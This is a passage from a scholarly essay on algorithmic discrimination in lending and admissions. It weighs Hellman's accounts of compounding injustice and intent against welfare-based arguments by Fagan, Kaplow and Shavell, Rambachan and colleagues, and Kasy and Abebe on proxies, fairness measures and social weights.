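The duty gives a decision maker a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because of what he suffered as a child. Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that an insurer should not charge Amy more, but an insurer that acted alone would lose customers to its rivals, so a law may have to bind them all. She cites a count of forty-two American states that prohibit at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. She allows that in lending and hiring the duty may help only people who fall just short of the cutoff. A lender does not need proof that injustice caused a correlation, but should act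 on the best evidence it has, and its reason to act grows stronger as the evidence does.

None of this requires malice, but the condition that clears the rival shopkeeper does depend on the decision maker's reasons. Suppose that unequal pay for women explains why the three banks' divorced applicants are four times as likely to default as the others. The knowing lender then compounds that injustice, because it counts the extra risk against them. The unaware lender relies on the same risk without having traced its cause, so its fault, if any, is in ignoring evidence it could have had. The hostile lender refuses divorced people because it dislikes them, and would do so even if they always repaid. It adds to their losses, but their extra risk isn't its reason, so on a strict reading it oddly doesn't compound an injustice, just as the rival shopkeeper doesn't.

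If divorced people default more often only because two households cost more to run than one, none of the banks compounds an injustice. Hellman considers a similar case, in which Brett grew up in a family of criminals and data suggest that a family history of crime predicts reoffending. Readers who don't want a parole board to count his family history against him may think that people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Hellman leaves that possibility open but limits her argument to injustice, where she is more confident.

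### Whether compounding is a wrong of its own

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that an accurate prediction can be objectionable, but he doubts whether her examples reveal a distinct wrong. He tests this by removing other features of the examples that might explain why they trouble us.

One explanation for our reactions is a concern for the badly off. Amy is already worse off than most people through no fault of her own, and raising her premium makes her worse off still. Many people think that is a reason not to raise it, whatever caused her situation and whatever the insurer's reasons. Eidelson contrasts this concern, which is about piling burdens onto the same people, with Hellman's, which is about attaching further effects to the same chain of causes. He notes that Lippert-Rasmussen similarly distinguishes Hellman's duty from a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse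 off. If the latter duty explains our reactions, a lender that compounds an injustice without showing disrespect does wrong only by adding too much to someone's existing burden.

The other is the message that profiting from an injustice sends. An insurer that uses domestic violence as a variable in a pricing formula can seem to find the violence acceptable, especially to victims who already suspect that powerful institutions don't take it seriously. To show that this reaction doesn't depend on compounding, Eidelson imagines a wealthy Black woman who has recently emigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. A decision maker denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of American racism. The decision doesn't compound any wrong she has suffered, yet it seems to Eidelson as troubling as decisions that do.

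Eidelson's own explanation is forward-looking. He thinks inequality does special damage when it follows a visible line such as race. Employers who expect less of a group give its members less reason to invest in skills, which then confirms the expectation. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread each person's bad luck to others, and stigma makes everyone else less inclined to help. An accurate algorithm reproduces this pattern because it has learned it. On this view, the pattern would be just as bad if it had come about innocently. The view also explains some laws that Hellman's duty cannot, such as restrictions on minimum heights for prison guards. These minimums exclude more women than men, but women are not shorter because anybody wronged them.

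He acknowledges that his account has a drawback for borrowers. If a bank relaxed its criteria to make more loans to Black applicants and many of them then lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. His concern would then favour the original criteria, even though they produced the larger disparity in approvals.

Hellman's articles offer a partial reply. She regards discrimination as wrong for several reasons, and argues that disparate treatment deserves stricter rules than disparate impact because it usually demeans people as well as often compounding injustice. If Eidelson is right that profiting from injustice is objectionable for what it expresses, some of the cases Hellman explains as compounding injustice can be explained as demeaning instead. That explanation doesn't cover the underpaid woman, because a minimum income requirement expresses very little. Concern for the badly off would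 cover her, but it would equally cover a man whose pay had dropped to $48,000 through illness. Hellman's view requires that the woman have a stronger complaint than he does, and that she have it against the bank as well as her employer. Hellman's reason is that the bank makes itself a participant by using the employer's wrong, which is more than causing a further loss.

### Class Rank and Zip Codes

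In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* addresses what universities may do next, using two hypothetical policies at state universities. Under Class Rank, a university admits the top ten percent of the graduating class at every high school in its state, partly because this will probably make its students more racially diverse. Under Zip Codes, another university marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes, partly because this will probably make its students less racially diverse. Both policies are facially neutral, both affect diversity because race correlates with where people live, and both universities chose them with race in mind.

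Well before the 2023 decision, Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole assumed in *Discrimination by Proxy* (1997) that deliberately using a neutral trait to select people with a protected one violates the principle against discrimination. They argued that constitutional doctrine on the subject was inconsistent. Hellman describes the current conflict. Supreme Court justices have repeatedly urged universities to try race-neutral routes to diversity, which suggests that Class Rank is lawful. But the Court also treats a neutral rule as discriminatory if officials adopted it because of its effect on a protected group, which suggests that Class Rank is unlawful. Hellman sets out three ways to read the US Constitution's equal protection clause, which requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws.

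| Reading | What the clause forbids | Class Rank | Zip Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Thread | Treating people differently by race | Lawful | Lawful |
| Interwoven Threads | Treating people differently by race, and intending to select them by race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Distinct Threads | Treating people differently by race and, as a separate matter, intending to harm them | Lawful | Unlawful |

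Single Thread makes motive irrelevant, a position that the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon has defended. Under it, courts would have to abandon a line of cases about motive and let a state university use ZIP codes to shut out Black students. Interwoven Threads fits those cases better but makes too many policies suspect. If a state offered free pre-kindergarten to every child in order to narrow racial gaps in education, the programme would be suspect, while an identical programme adopted simply because it benefits young children would be fine. Hellman finds it absurd to treat two programmes with the same outcome differently because of motive, and she admits that the example gives some support to Single Thread.

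She nevertheless defends Distinct Threads, under which one kind of motive still matters. She argues that when the Supreme Court has struck down a neutral law because of officials' motives, the motive was a wish to hurt someone. Her central example is a 1973 case about a food stamp rule aimed at hippies, in which the Court condemned "a bare congressional desire to harm a politically unpopular group". Hippies are not a protected class, and courts ordinarily uphold such rules if they can imagine any sensible purpose for them. Because one was easy to imagine here, she infers that the wish to harm was enough to condemn the rule. She traces the prohibition on acting from such a wish to a basic duty of governments, which exist to benefit the people they govern.

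Hellman blames part of the confusion on the phrase "discriminatory intent", which can mean intending to sort people by race or intending to sort them wrongfully. She concedes that the cases on electoral districts are the best evidence against her, because the courts used some language condemning the sorting of voters by race even for benign reasons. She answers that the legislators in those cases were separating voters of different races, and that this separation is itself a harm.

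Another challenge comes from the Court's remark that admissions are zero-sum, so a preference for some applicants is a penalty for others. If so, someone who intends to admit more Black students seems to intend to admit fewer Asian or white ones. Hellman replies that wanting to benefit one group doesn't require wanting to harm another, even when they compete for the same places. A legislature can want to reward veterans without wanting to hold women back, even if it knows that nearly all veterans are men. In a 2023 essay on the zero-sum argument, she had warned that the Court's reasoning makes a policy's effects relevant to whether it treats race as a negative, which weakens the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

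### Harm that the decision maker doesn't recognise

On Hellman's account, an employer can intend harm even if he believes he is helping. Suppose he marks down applicants with a recent gap in their work history because he wants to exclude mothers of young children, who he believes are happier at home. His aim is a fact about his mind, but a court decides objectively whether what he aimed at is a harm. He aimed to exclude women from jobs, and exclusion from jobs is a harm, so he intended harm.

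A harder example is a university that uses neutral criteria to make its student body racially uniform because it sincerely believes students learn better that way. The policy doesn't classify anyone by race, and nobody involved feels any hostility. Hellman thinks the Court would and should reject the policy, but under her theory it can do so only by holding that racial isolation is a harm.

Her rule about intent therefore depends on a prior judgment about which effects are bad, so judges who disagree about the effects will also disagree about which intentions are forbidden. The head of credit who refuses loans to divorced people to keep them out of debt for their own good is in the same position as the employer, and a court applying Hellman's test would count the refusals as harm whatever he believed.

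The test applies to governments, so we have to imagine that a state owns the lenders. The hostile lender then acts unconstitutionally, even if marital status gets no special constitutional protection, because the test protected hippies, who had no special protection either. The knowing and unaware lenders lack the forbidden intention, although their customers lose just as much.

### The passages that Fagan cites

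Fagan cites the 2024 article to support two steps in his case for ignoring intent. He observes that strict liability rules in tort law disregard mental states, and he refers readers to pages 1929 to 1931, which discuss strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to a government's reasons. Hellman argues there that strict scrutiny applies whenever a government treats people differently by race, whatever its motive. A prosecutor may not remove jurors because they are Black, even if race does predict distrust of the prosecution's case, and a university that wanted to help minority applicants had to meet the same standard as one that wanted to exclude them.

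Strict scrutiny resembles strict liability in that good intentions don't change the standard, but a government can still survive strict scrutiny by showing that it had a compelling reason. More importantly, Hellman is describing rules on those pages that treat people differently because of a protected trait. Fagan says lawmakers also ignore intent when a facially neutral variable serves as a proxy, but Hellman holds that an intent to harm is decisive for neutral rules.

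She also considers the objection that courts skip the question of motive in such cases only because an explicit racial classification proves a bad one. She replies that the motive can't be malice, because affirmative action involved none, so it can only be the intention to classify by race. If that intention is objectionable because classifying by race is objectionable, the intention adds nothing. She makes an exception, which goes back to *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, for police who look for a suspect of the race that a witness described. In her view, they are relying on a generalisation about witnesses rather than about a race. She notes that Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis have criticised that argument.

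Fagan also credits Hellman with discussing the two bombers and cites her note 147, but in the printed article that note only cites a case on voting districts. The bombers appear on page 1945 and in note 166. Hellman uses them to explain how to find out what someone intends. We ask whether the bomber would still attack the factory if the civilians could escape unharmed. If so, killing them was not the aim. The test fails for an admissions officer who wants to raise the percentage of Black and Latino students, because percentages have to add up to a hundred and she cannot imagine raising one without lowering another. Hellman warns against concluding that the officer therefore intends the reduction, which would confuse the test for intention with intention itself.

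Fagan concludes from the bomber cases that lawmakers should look only at outcomes, but Hellman does not. She reports that such cases appear to support the moral relevance of intention, mentions elsewhere that Thomson and Scanlon disagree, and builds her constitutional argument without settling the question. Her test does work for banks, which have no fixed number of places to fill, and it distinguishes the knowing lender from the hostile one.

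### Whether the three accounts fit together

In the 2025 paper, a draft she presented at New York University, Hellman says that deliberately using one trait as a proxy for another has no special significance. A year earlier, she had treated intent to harm as decisive for governments. The two claims are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Hellman distinguishes describing a variable as a proxy from saying that we should treat it as one. The statistical, historical and intentional definitions all describe real uses of the word, and she sees no way to choose among them as descriptions. People want to know when using a neutral variable should count as using the protected trait itself, and so carry the same heavy burden of justification. Her answer depends on what discrimination is and on why the law protects certain traits.

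Hellman borrows a distinction between reasons and causes from the philosopher Lily Hu to explain what discrimination is. In one example, Jack has to hire either Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is Black. He rejects race as a consideration, but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race, and hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he recognises. Hellman takes the causal view, as she did in 2024, when she classed implicit bias as differential treatment by race and not as a kind of intention. On this view, an algorithm can use proxies even though it has no reasons of its own.

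Hellman requires more than a causal link for a neutral variable to count as a proxy. Using the variable must also express something similar to using the trait, because she thinks the law protects traits that can be used to demean people. Attending Wellesley, a women's college, counts as a proxy for sex even if software marks down its graduates without anyone intending it. ZIP code is a closer call in lending, but she finds it plausible that it counts, because the public associates refusing loans by neighbourhood with race. Being the first in one's family to attend college is not a proxy for race in this sense, even when a university favours such applicants to admit more Black and Latino students.

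On this account, if counting a name change against people expresses much the same thing as counting their divorce against them, all three banks have to justify themselves as though they had asked about marital status. Fagan's strict liability for near-perfect substitutes also ignores motive, but his test is statistical, so he would find joint accounts just as suspect as the name change, while Hellman probably would not.

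Hellman's 2024 rule about intent is separate from this test. In her view, a government that acts from malice breaks a duty to the people it governs, whether or not it has discriminated in the sense her other work explains. She can therefore hold both that a bad motive doesn't make a distinction wrongful discrimination and that it makes a law unconstitutional. Someone persuaded by Thomson will still ask why citizens should lose a useful law because the lawmakers behind it were hateful. Existing doctrine reduces this difficulty, since a state that acted partly from a forbidden motive can save its law by proving that it would have adopted the same law anyway.

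The accounts are consistent, but they leave a gap. Suppose the hostile lender is a private bank and uses only the number of joint accounts. The rule expresses little about divorced people, so it doesn't demean them. The bank acts from dislike, not because of any risk that injustice created, so it doesn't compound an injustice. And it isn't a government, so the third account doesn't apply. Hellman can agree that the bank discriminates against divorced people in the descriptive sense and that its head of credit is malicious. But none of her three accounts explains why the refusals are wrong, even though most people would condemn this case first.

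## The welfare argument that only outcomes count

Welfare economists can object to that last bank, the private one that refuses divorced people out of dislike, without deciding whether it wronged anyone. They only need to show that another decision rule would serve the bank's lawful business equally well and do less harm.

### A formula with no place for motive

Let H(d) be the harm a decision rule d does to the people it affects, and K(d) the cost of finding the rule and getting the lender to use it. Among the rules that reach a given lawful goal, lawmakers should choose the one with the smallest H(d) + K(d). Neither term includes the reason anyone adopted the rule.

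Suppose a larger bank uses rule A and refuses 300 divorced applicants who would have repaid. Each loses $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere, so H(A) is $600,000. Under rule B, the bank would earn exactly as much and refuse only 120 such applicants, so H(B) is $240,000. The bank already has rule A, so K(A) is zero. Rule B is better if finding it and putting it into use costs less than $360,000. That threshold is the same whether the head of credit chose rule A to keep divorced people out, kept it for the profits, or never noticed its effect on them.

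If those are one year's applicants and the bank could use rule B for five years, switching would save $1.8 million, and a much more expensive search would be worthwhile. But the bank has no reason to pay for the search, because rule B earns it nothing extra. This is true whether the lender is unaware or hostile, so the argument supports legal pressure on both. A hostile lender might fight harder or look for a new proxy, but the formula would include only the extra harm or cost that resulted, not the malice itself.

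### Kaplow and Shavell on fairness

Kaplow and Shavell, two economists at Harvard Law School, made the general case for leaving motive out. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argued in the law review article *Fairness versus Welfare*, which they expanded into a book the next year, that lawmakers should judge legal rules entirely by their effects on people's wellbeing. After critics replied to the book, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) restated the position and defined its terms in an essay also titled *Fairness Versus Welfare*.

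Kaplow and Shavell define wellbeing very broadly, to include anything that people value, such as art, the happiness of others and even fairness itself. If someone is upset to learn that a bank despises divorced people, the calculation includes that distress at its actual size, but it adds nothing for malice that affects nobody. In the case of Helen, the admissions officer whose secret racism does her applicants no harm, their method would record no loss.

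Kaplow and Shavell call a principle a notion of fairness if it gives any weight to something other than wellbeing. One example is the principle that malicious lending is worse than careless lending even when everyone is equally well off. Kaplow and Shavell admit that such principles conflict with welfare by definition. Their more striking claim is that following any such principle will sometimes make everyone worse off. This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a policy is better than another if everyone is better off under it.

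The simplest argument for counting only outcomes uses a symmetric case, in which everyone has the same chance of being on either side of a rule. Suppose 1,000 people are all equally likely to divorce and be refused a loan, and they share the costs of banks and courts equally. One law punishes lenders that mean to exclude divorced people. The refusals it fails to prevent and the trials about motive cost $700,000 a year. Another law ignores motive and costs $500,000 a year. Each person can expect to lose $700 a year under the first law and $500 under the second. A lawmaker who chooses the first law because it singles out the real wrongdoers therefore raises everyone's expected loss by $200 a year.

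Kaplow and Shavell concede that real policies almost never make everyone better off or everyone worse off, but argue that a principle that is flawed in the simplest case is still flawed in complicated ones. They add that the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society all ask people to reason as if their situation were symmetric.

*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2001) gives a general proof of the claim in its title, and Kaplow and Shavell's 2004 reply under the same title spells out that the proof requires a continuity condition. Suppose a hostile lender refuses 300 people in one world, an unaware lender refuses the same 300 in another, and every person is exactly as well off in both. A judge ranks the hostile world lower purely because of the motive. If everyone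 in the hostile world then receives a small enough sum of money, continuity means that the ranking does not reverse. The judge still ranks the hostile world lower, although everyone is now better off there than in the other world.

The proof shows that caring about motive for its own sake can leave everyone worse off, but not that nobody should care about it. Someone who agrees with Slavny and Parr about Helen already believes that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, and may accept that a few cents each do not make up for the wrong. Someone else could reject continuity and hold that no sum of money compensates for malice, though this is hard to defend in the case of a loan. Taggart, in another article titled *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that the Pareto argument has limits, and recalls that the thesis caused controversy among legal academics because it implied that many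 of them were neglecting an important part of their job.

Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why notions of fairness are so attractive, and argue that they often work as rough indicators of welfare. For example, people who wish others harm usually do more of it, so a habit of condemning malice is useful. But a lawmaker who already knows how many people each of two lending models will refuse does not need the indicator.

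### Fagan's bombers

Fagan reaches a similar conclusion about proxies from fewer philosophical assumptions, since he takes lawful goals as given and asks only whether another tool would discriminate less. In his version of the two bombers, the factory raid and the terror raid each kill 100 civilians. He grants that the terror bomber may be more blameworthy, but thinks a lawmaker should look for another method. If precision-guided missiles would destroy the factory and kill 50 civilians, the army should use them, whatever either bomber intended.

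The example shows that the army should use the missiles. Hardly anyone disagrees, and believers in double effect also expect attackers to limit civilian deaths. But Fagan compares 100 deaths with 50, whereas the dispute about intent concerns raids that kill the same number.

A harder test would be a case where the worse intent produces the better outcome. Suppose the army has no missiles, and a terror raid that kills 50 would shorten the war as much as a factory raid that kills 100. If only outcomes count, the terror raid is better, which many people would refuse to accept. Fagan could answer that terrorising civilians is an unlawful goal, so his framework forbids the raid regardless of how many people it kills. But that answer depends on what the bomber is trying to achieve, so intent would still count as part of how the goal is defined.

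Fagan's argument does much better on the equivalent test in lending. If a hostile lender happens to use rule B and an unaware lender uses rule A, the unaware lender does $360,000 more harm, and a regulator with time for only one investigation should probably choose that lender. The bomber cases leave out punishment, though, and the regulator might well punish the hostile lender more severely.

### The exception for near-perfect substitutes

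Fagan would weigh each case separately, with strict liability for near-perfect substitutes as his only exception. In his example, a university routinely rejects applicants with an accent, and accent matches foreign birth 95 percent of the time. He justifies the exception by equating knowing use of such a variable with disparate treatment, but he also says that intentions do not matter.

Those two statements are hard to combine. If liability requires knowledge, the unaware lender is not liable, and state of mind counts after all. If liability is strict, Fagan does not need his observation that a strong link is easy to notice, which suggests the lender knew about it.

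The cost formula justifies the exception better than knowledge does. If a proxy only screens for a protected trait, dropping it reduces harm with almost no loss. A flat ban therefore gives the same result as a full calculation, without the expense of a trial. On this reading, the exception is a shortcut consistent with the rest of his argument.

A flat ban stops being a shortcut when the proxy also serves a lawful purpose. A bank that stops using name changes and joint accounts may predict default less well, and a flat ban ignores that loss. Fagan's admissions example has the same problem. A university has 40,000 applicants, 100 of whom attended schools so segregated that the school is a perfect substitute for race. The university believes that the school variable improves its decisions about the other 39,900 and that running two separate algorithms would cost too much. Fagan thinks the law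 would probably prohibit the variable anyway, because places are limited and using it affects every applicant's chances. He may be right about what courts would do, but he does not reach that conclusion by comparing costs.

Elsewhere in the article he writes that even perfect substitutes for sex or age may be lawful if a business needs them and has no alternative. Those cases then fall back under the general rule, and the exception covers little more than proxies that no business needs.

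### Three tests for proxies

Fagan proposes comparing decision rules by their proxy power, his term for how much a protected trait explains a model's predictions through its proxies. He considers three ways the law could use this measure.

Fagan rejects a general ban on proxies because it takes no account of the value of the goals they help to reach. Race correlates with income, health, ZIP code and perhaps hundreds of other variables, so a lender that had to avoid them all would have little information left to use. He would ban only proxies that are near-perfect substitutes for the protected trait.

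Fagan's main proposal is a comparative test, under which the law favours whichever of two equally accurate models has less proxy power. He illustrates it with a study by Tobias Berg and colleagues, which covered about 250,000 credit purchases from the retailer Wayfair's German site. Details such as the shopper's device, email provider and time of purchase predicted default on these small loans better than a credit score did. Android users defaulted 1.79 percent of the time and Mac users 0.69 percent. Such details probably correlate with race, since cheaper phones go with lower incomes. Fagan supposes that a model built on these details is as accurate as one built on credit score, income and age, but that race indirectly explains 5 percent of the variation in repayment in the first model and 8 percent in the second. The first is then the less discriminatory alternative.

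The remaining option is a cap on proxy power. Measurements of proxy power are imprecise, and courts might learn from experience that they can't reliably distinguish scores below, say, 5 percent. They would then prefer a model that scored 4 percent to one that scored 6, but ignore differences between models that both scored under 5. A lender could stop searching once it had a model under the cap. In the formula, a cap reduces K by saving on searches and expert evidence, but increases H if lawmakers set it too high. Fagan expects caps to suit stable fields such as lending and admissions better than hiring in a fast-changing industry.

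### Scoring the bank's own model

All three tests need a reliable measure of proxy power, and one that Fagan offers fails on his own example. In what he calls the cumulative R-squared analysis, an analyst records a model's R-squared, which is the share of the variation in an outcome that the model explains, then adds the protected trait and records it again. If R-squared rises from 65 to 70 percent when the analyst adds race, race explains 5 percent of the variation in repayment in that model. By this measure, the model with the smaller increase is less discriminatory.

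In the lending example, the name change and the joint accounts already explain all the variation in default, so adding marital status cannot raise R-squared. A model that consists entirely of proxies for marital status therefore gets the best possible score, an increase of zero.

The measure goes wrong because it captures only what the trait adds to a model that includes the proxies. The better the proxies stand in for the trait, the less the trait adds. Suppose that marital status explains 30 percent of the variation in default and that past missed payments, which are unrelated to marital status in this example, explain another 40 percent. A bank that uses two perfect proxies for marital status gets an R-squared of 30 percent, and adding marital status doesn't change that, so the score is zero. A bank that uses missed payments gets 40 percent, and adding marital status raises it to 70, so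 the score is 30. The second bank predicts default more accurately and uses no proxies, but its model would fail a 5 percent cap and the first bank's would pass.

Fagan's replacement model, which uses military service, also scores zero, so the measure could not distinguish it from the model it was meant to improve on. The replacement is also impossible as well as improbable, because if marital status explains all the variation in default, a variable unrelated to marital status cannot explain all of it too.

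Fagan warns that cumulative R-squared can mislead when a model is biased or when one model has many more variables than the other, and that its usefulness depends on context. But the problem with the bank's model would remain even with perfect data.

His other measure multiplies how strongly each variable correlates with the trait by how much it contributes to the prediction, then adds up the products. He calls it intuitive but potentially inaccurate. It does much better on the bank's model. Each of the two variables explains half of default, and since default and marital status coincide in this example, each also explains half of marital status. If both quantities are measured by R-squared, each variable scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the total is 0.5. A variable unrelated to marital status correctly scores zero.

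A single variable that matched marital status perfectly would score 1, but the same information spread evenly over ten unrelated variables would score only 0.1. A lender could therefore improve its score by replacing one strong proxy with many weak ones that together reveal just as much, and machine learning does this without anyone intending it.

In a footnote, Fagan mentions a method devised by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The analyst estimates a model that includes the protected trait, then sets the trait's contribution to zero and measures how well the other variables predict on their own. This would give the right answer for the bank. Once marital status is in the model, the name change and the joint accounts contribute nothing, so all of the bank's predictive power must have come through marital status. But Fagan cites later work showing that the method often requires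 the trait to be independent of the other predictors, and proxies are by their nature correlated with it.

### Comparing results instead

An argument about outcomes should not need to measure proxy power. Harm depends on who a model refuses and what those people lose, and proxy power determines neither. Two models with the same proxy power can refuse very different numbers of people if one has a stricter cut-off. Rule A would do $360,000 more harm than rule B even if it had less proxy power.

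Fagan's most persuasive examples compare results. In one, an employer fills 100 posts using a model that includes each applicant's undergraduate major, which correlates with sex, and the model recommends 60 men and 40 women. Without that variable it recommends 50 of each, and the projected profit is $20 million either way. In another, a committee votes on 300 candidates for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40. Nobody can inspect the variables the committee members considered, but the rejected candidates may be able to produce an algorithm that promotes more older people with the same projected profit. Fagan thinks they should then win, whatever the committee was thinking. He notes in a footnote that when algorithms compete, "outputs can simply be compared".

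Judging a model by its variables also makes cheating easier. Fagan worries that a university could choose its students by a secret process, then build a fictitious model that produces the same list with little proxy power. He suggests favouring models with fewer variables, or requiring the university to announce its algorithm before choosing students. A court that looked only at results would need neither remedy, because the fictitious model admits the same students as the secret process.

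Measuring proxy power can still help people find better rules, because a variable that reveals a lot about a protected trait and adds little to the prediction is the obvious one to try removing. Deciding who should search is harder. Lenders have the data and the expertise, but they would also decide when to stop searching, and Fagan does not trust them to make that decision honestly. He would instead give the task to plaintiffs, who would compete with lenders. Each side would build a model without seeing the test data, and a plaintiff would win if its model reached the lender's goal with less proxy power. The contest would match the formula exactly if it were judged on harm instead of proxy power.

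### When the regulator can see everything

Another group of economists starts from social welfare and gives nearly the opposite advice about proxies. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) derive "two irrelevance results", one for a planner who makes the decisions personally and one for a regulator who supervises private firms.

The planner can approve only a fixed share of applicants. The value of approving someone is their expected outcome, such as their chance of repaying a loan, multiplied by a weight for their group. Social welfare is the sum of these values over everyone approved, so the best policy is to approve applicants in order of weighted expected outcome until the places are filled. A planner who cares about equality gives the disadvantaged group a larger weight. If divorced applicants have a weight of 1.25, others have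 a weight of 1, and the cutoff is a weighted outcome of 0.90, the planner approves divorced applicants with more than a 72 percent chance of repaying and other applicants with more than a 90 percent chance.

The weights change only the cut-offs. Accurate predictions are useful however much the planner cares about equality, so the planner gives the algorithm every available variable, including the protected trait. This is true even when the data are biased. If managers' reviews understate women's performance, the planner still uses them and corrects the predictions afterwards. The planner would ignore the reviews only if it believed they were unrelated to real performance. A private bank could not simply copy this policy, because setting separate cut-offs for divorced applicants is disparate treatment.

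In the other half of the paper, some firms are prejudiced and place less value on good outcomes for the disadvantaged group. The regulator does not know which firms these are or which variables predict the outcome, and it can only ban variables. Banning the protected trait gives a prejudiced firm a reason to use every other variable that correlates with the trait, even if it believes the variable predicts nothing. Rambachan and colleagues call the result a flexibility trade-off. Permitting more variables lets unprejudiced firms predict better but also makes it easier for prejudiced firms to discriminate, and some discrimination always remains.

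The trade-off disappears if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see which variables are predictive, permit all of those, and ban the rest along with the trait itself. A prejudiced firm has to rank applicants just as an unprejudiced firm would, and in the model discrimination falls to zero. Disclosing only the decision rule does not help, because the regulator still cannot tell whether a variable is there to predict repayment or to exclude people. Although prejudice causes the whole problem in this model, the regulator can solve it without determining any firm's motive.

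Zero discrimination here, however, means only that a prejudiced firm makes the same decisions an unprejudiced firm would make in its position. The original three lenders refused the same 100 people, so the hostile one does not count as discriminating. In Fagan's example, the name change and the joint accounts both predict default, and marital status adds no predictive power beyond them, so the regulator would permit both variables. Fagan would want them removed if a model without them could be equally accurate.

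The advice differs because Fagan treats a disparity as a social cost to reduce, while the regulator in this model wants only what unprejudiced firms would choose. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They also assume that firms comply in good faith and that everyone agrees on which outcome matters.

### Profit and the distribution of wellbeing

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to using the unprejudiced firm as a standard. They argue that the leading definitions of algorithmic fairness allow any inequality that reflects differences in merit, where merit means usefulness to the decision maker. Those definitions also leave out inequality outside the algorithm and inequality within each group.

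Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives the example of a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profit. It passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to have elderly relatives to care for. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit as intended. Kasy proves a general version of this claim for decisions with two possible outcomes. The closer a firm comes to the profit it would make with perfect foresight, the more nearly it satisfies several standard fairness tests at once. By those tests, a bank's hostility towards divorced people is unfair only to the extent that it reduces the bank's profit.

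Kasy would evaluate an algorithm by its effect on the distribution of wellbeing. For each type of applicant, an analyst estimates how well off people would be with and without a loan. The algorithm's chance of approving that type determines how many end up in each position, and combining the types gives the distribution for the whole population. A social welfare function then scores that distribution, and it can give more weight to losses that fall on poor people. For example, if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, losing $2,000 hurts a person with an income of $30,000 about three times as much as a person with an income of $90,000. On that scale, H(A) would depend on who the 300 refused applicants were as well as on their number.

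Kasy and Abebe used records of defendants scored by Compas, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, to show that the two ways of judging an algorithm can give different results. They compared three sets of scores. The first lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one point. The second left the scores unchanged. The third gave the top score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the bottom score to everyone else.

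| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants labelled medium or high risk who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| White defendants labelled medium or high risk who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49 | 53 | 66 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| Range of the middle half of all defendants, in days | 24 | 25 | 60 |

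A common fairness test requires a risk label to mean the same thing for both groups. The scores come closer to passing at each step, and perfect prediction passes completely. But the estimated gap in average jail time nearly doubles at the first step, from about 12 days to 23. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within the groups grows at each step, but in their figures the gap between the groups barely changes at the second step, while the spread among individuals grows. The estimates also depend on what they call a strong assumption, that the scores are as good as random among people with the same characteristics, such as age and previous offences.

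Kasy thinks bias can matter because it may be one of the mechanisms that produce unequal wellbeing, and a government that wants to reduce inequality needs to know how much bias contributes. The importance of bias depends on the facts, as the importance of motive does in Kaplow and Shavell's argument.

### Who sets the weights

Calculating H requires someone to decide how much each person's loss counts. Suppose rule B refuses 120 creditworthy applicants, all divorced, while a third rule, C, refuses 100 creditworthy divorced applicants and 40 creditworthy applicants who have never married. If every $2,000 loss counts equally, rule B does $240,000 of harm and rule C does $280,000. If a divorced applicant's loss counts more than twice as much as anyone else's, rule C is better. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in welfare economics the weights come from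 a social planner, who may be real or fictitious. Critics can fairly reply that nobody elected a fictitious planner, and that two economists using different weights can each claim that their own conclusion minimises social cost.

Kaplow and Shavell's thesis allows any weights that depend only on how well off people are, and they treat the choice among these as a separate question. A lawmaker may count the losses of divorced applicants double because they have less money, but not because the lender was malicious. The thesis therefore excludes the weights that Lippert-Rasmussen defends, which depend partly on what people deserve.

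Lawmakers can also rule out some policies without choosing any weights. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical methods for choosing policies, describes an approach that starts by keeping only the policies on the Pareto frontier, where no group can gain unless another loses. Suppose the only creditworthy applicants that rules A and B refuse are divorced. If rule B costs almost nothing to find, rule A drops out, because switching to B helps divorced applicants at nobody's expense. Rules B and C both remain, and the lawmaker still needs some view of fairness to choose between them. The approach is most useful when existing rules were carelessly designed, since many changes are then likely to harm no one.

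Refusing to choose weights doesn't avoid the problem either. Kasy and Abebe show how to work backwards from an existing rule to the weights that would make it the best one. If a loan would be worth $2,000 to an applicant and would cost the bank $500 on average, refusing it makes sense only if a dollar to the applicant counts for less than 25 cents to the bank. They suggest reading such figures as a measure of each person's social power. On that reading, a lender's refusals imply a view about the relative importance of its customers, even if the lender claims to have none.

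### Who sets the goal

The choice of goal can matter even more, because it determines which rules lawmakers can compare. Suppose that rule B earns the bank $10,000 less than rule A but saves its customers $360,000. If the lawful goal is the highest possible profit, rule B is excluded because it doesn't reach that goal. Kaplow and Shavell would count the bank's $10,000 as one more loss and recommend rule B as long as finding it cost less than the net gain of $350,000. Fagan's framework weighs everything except the lender's goal, so it is only partly an argument that outcomes should decide.

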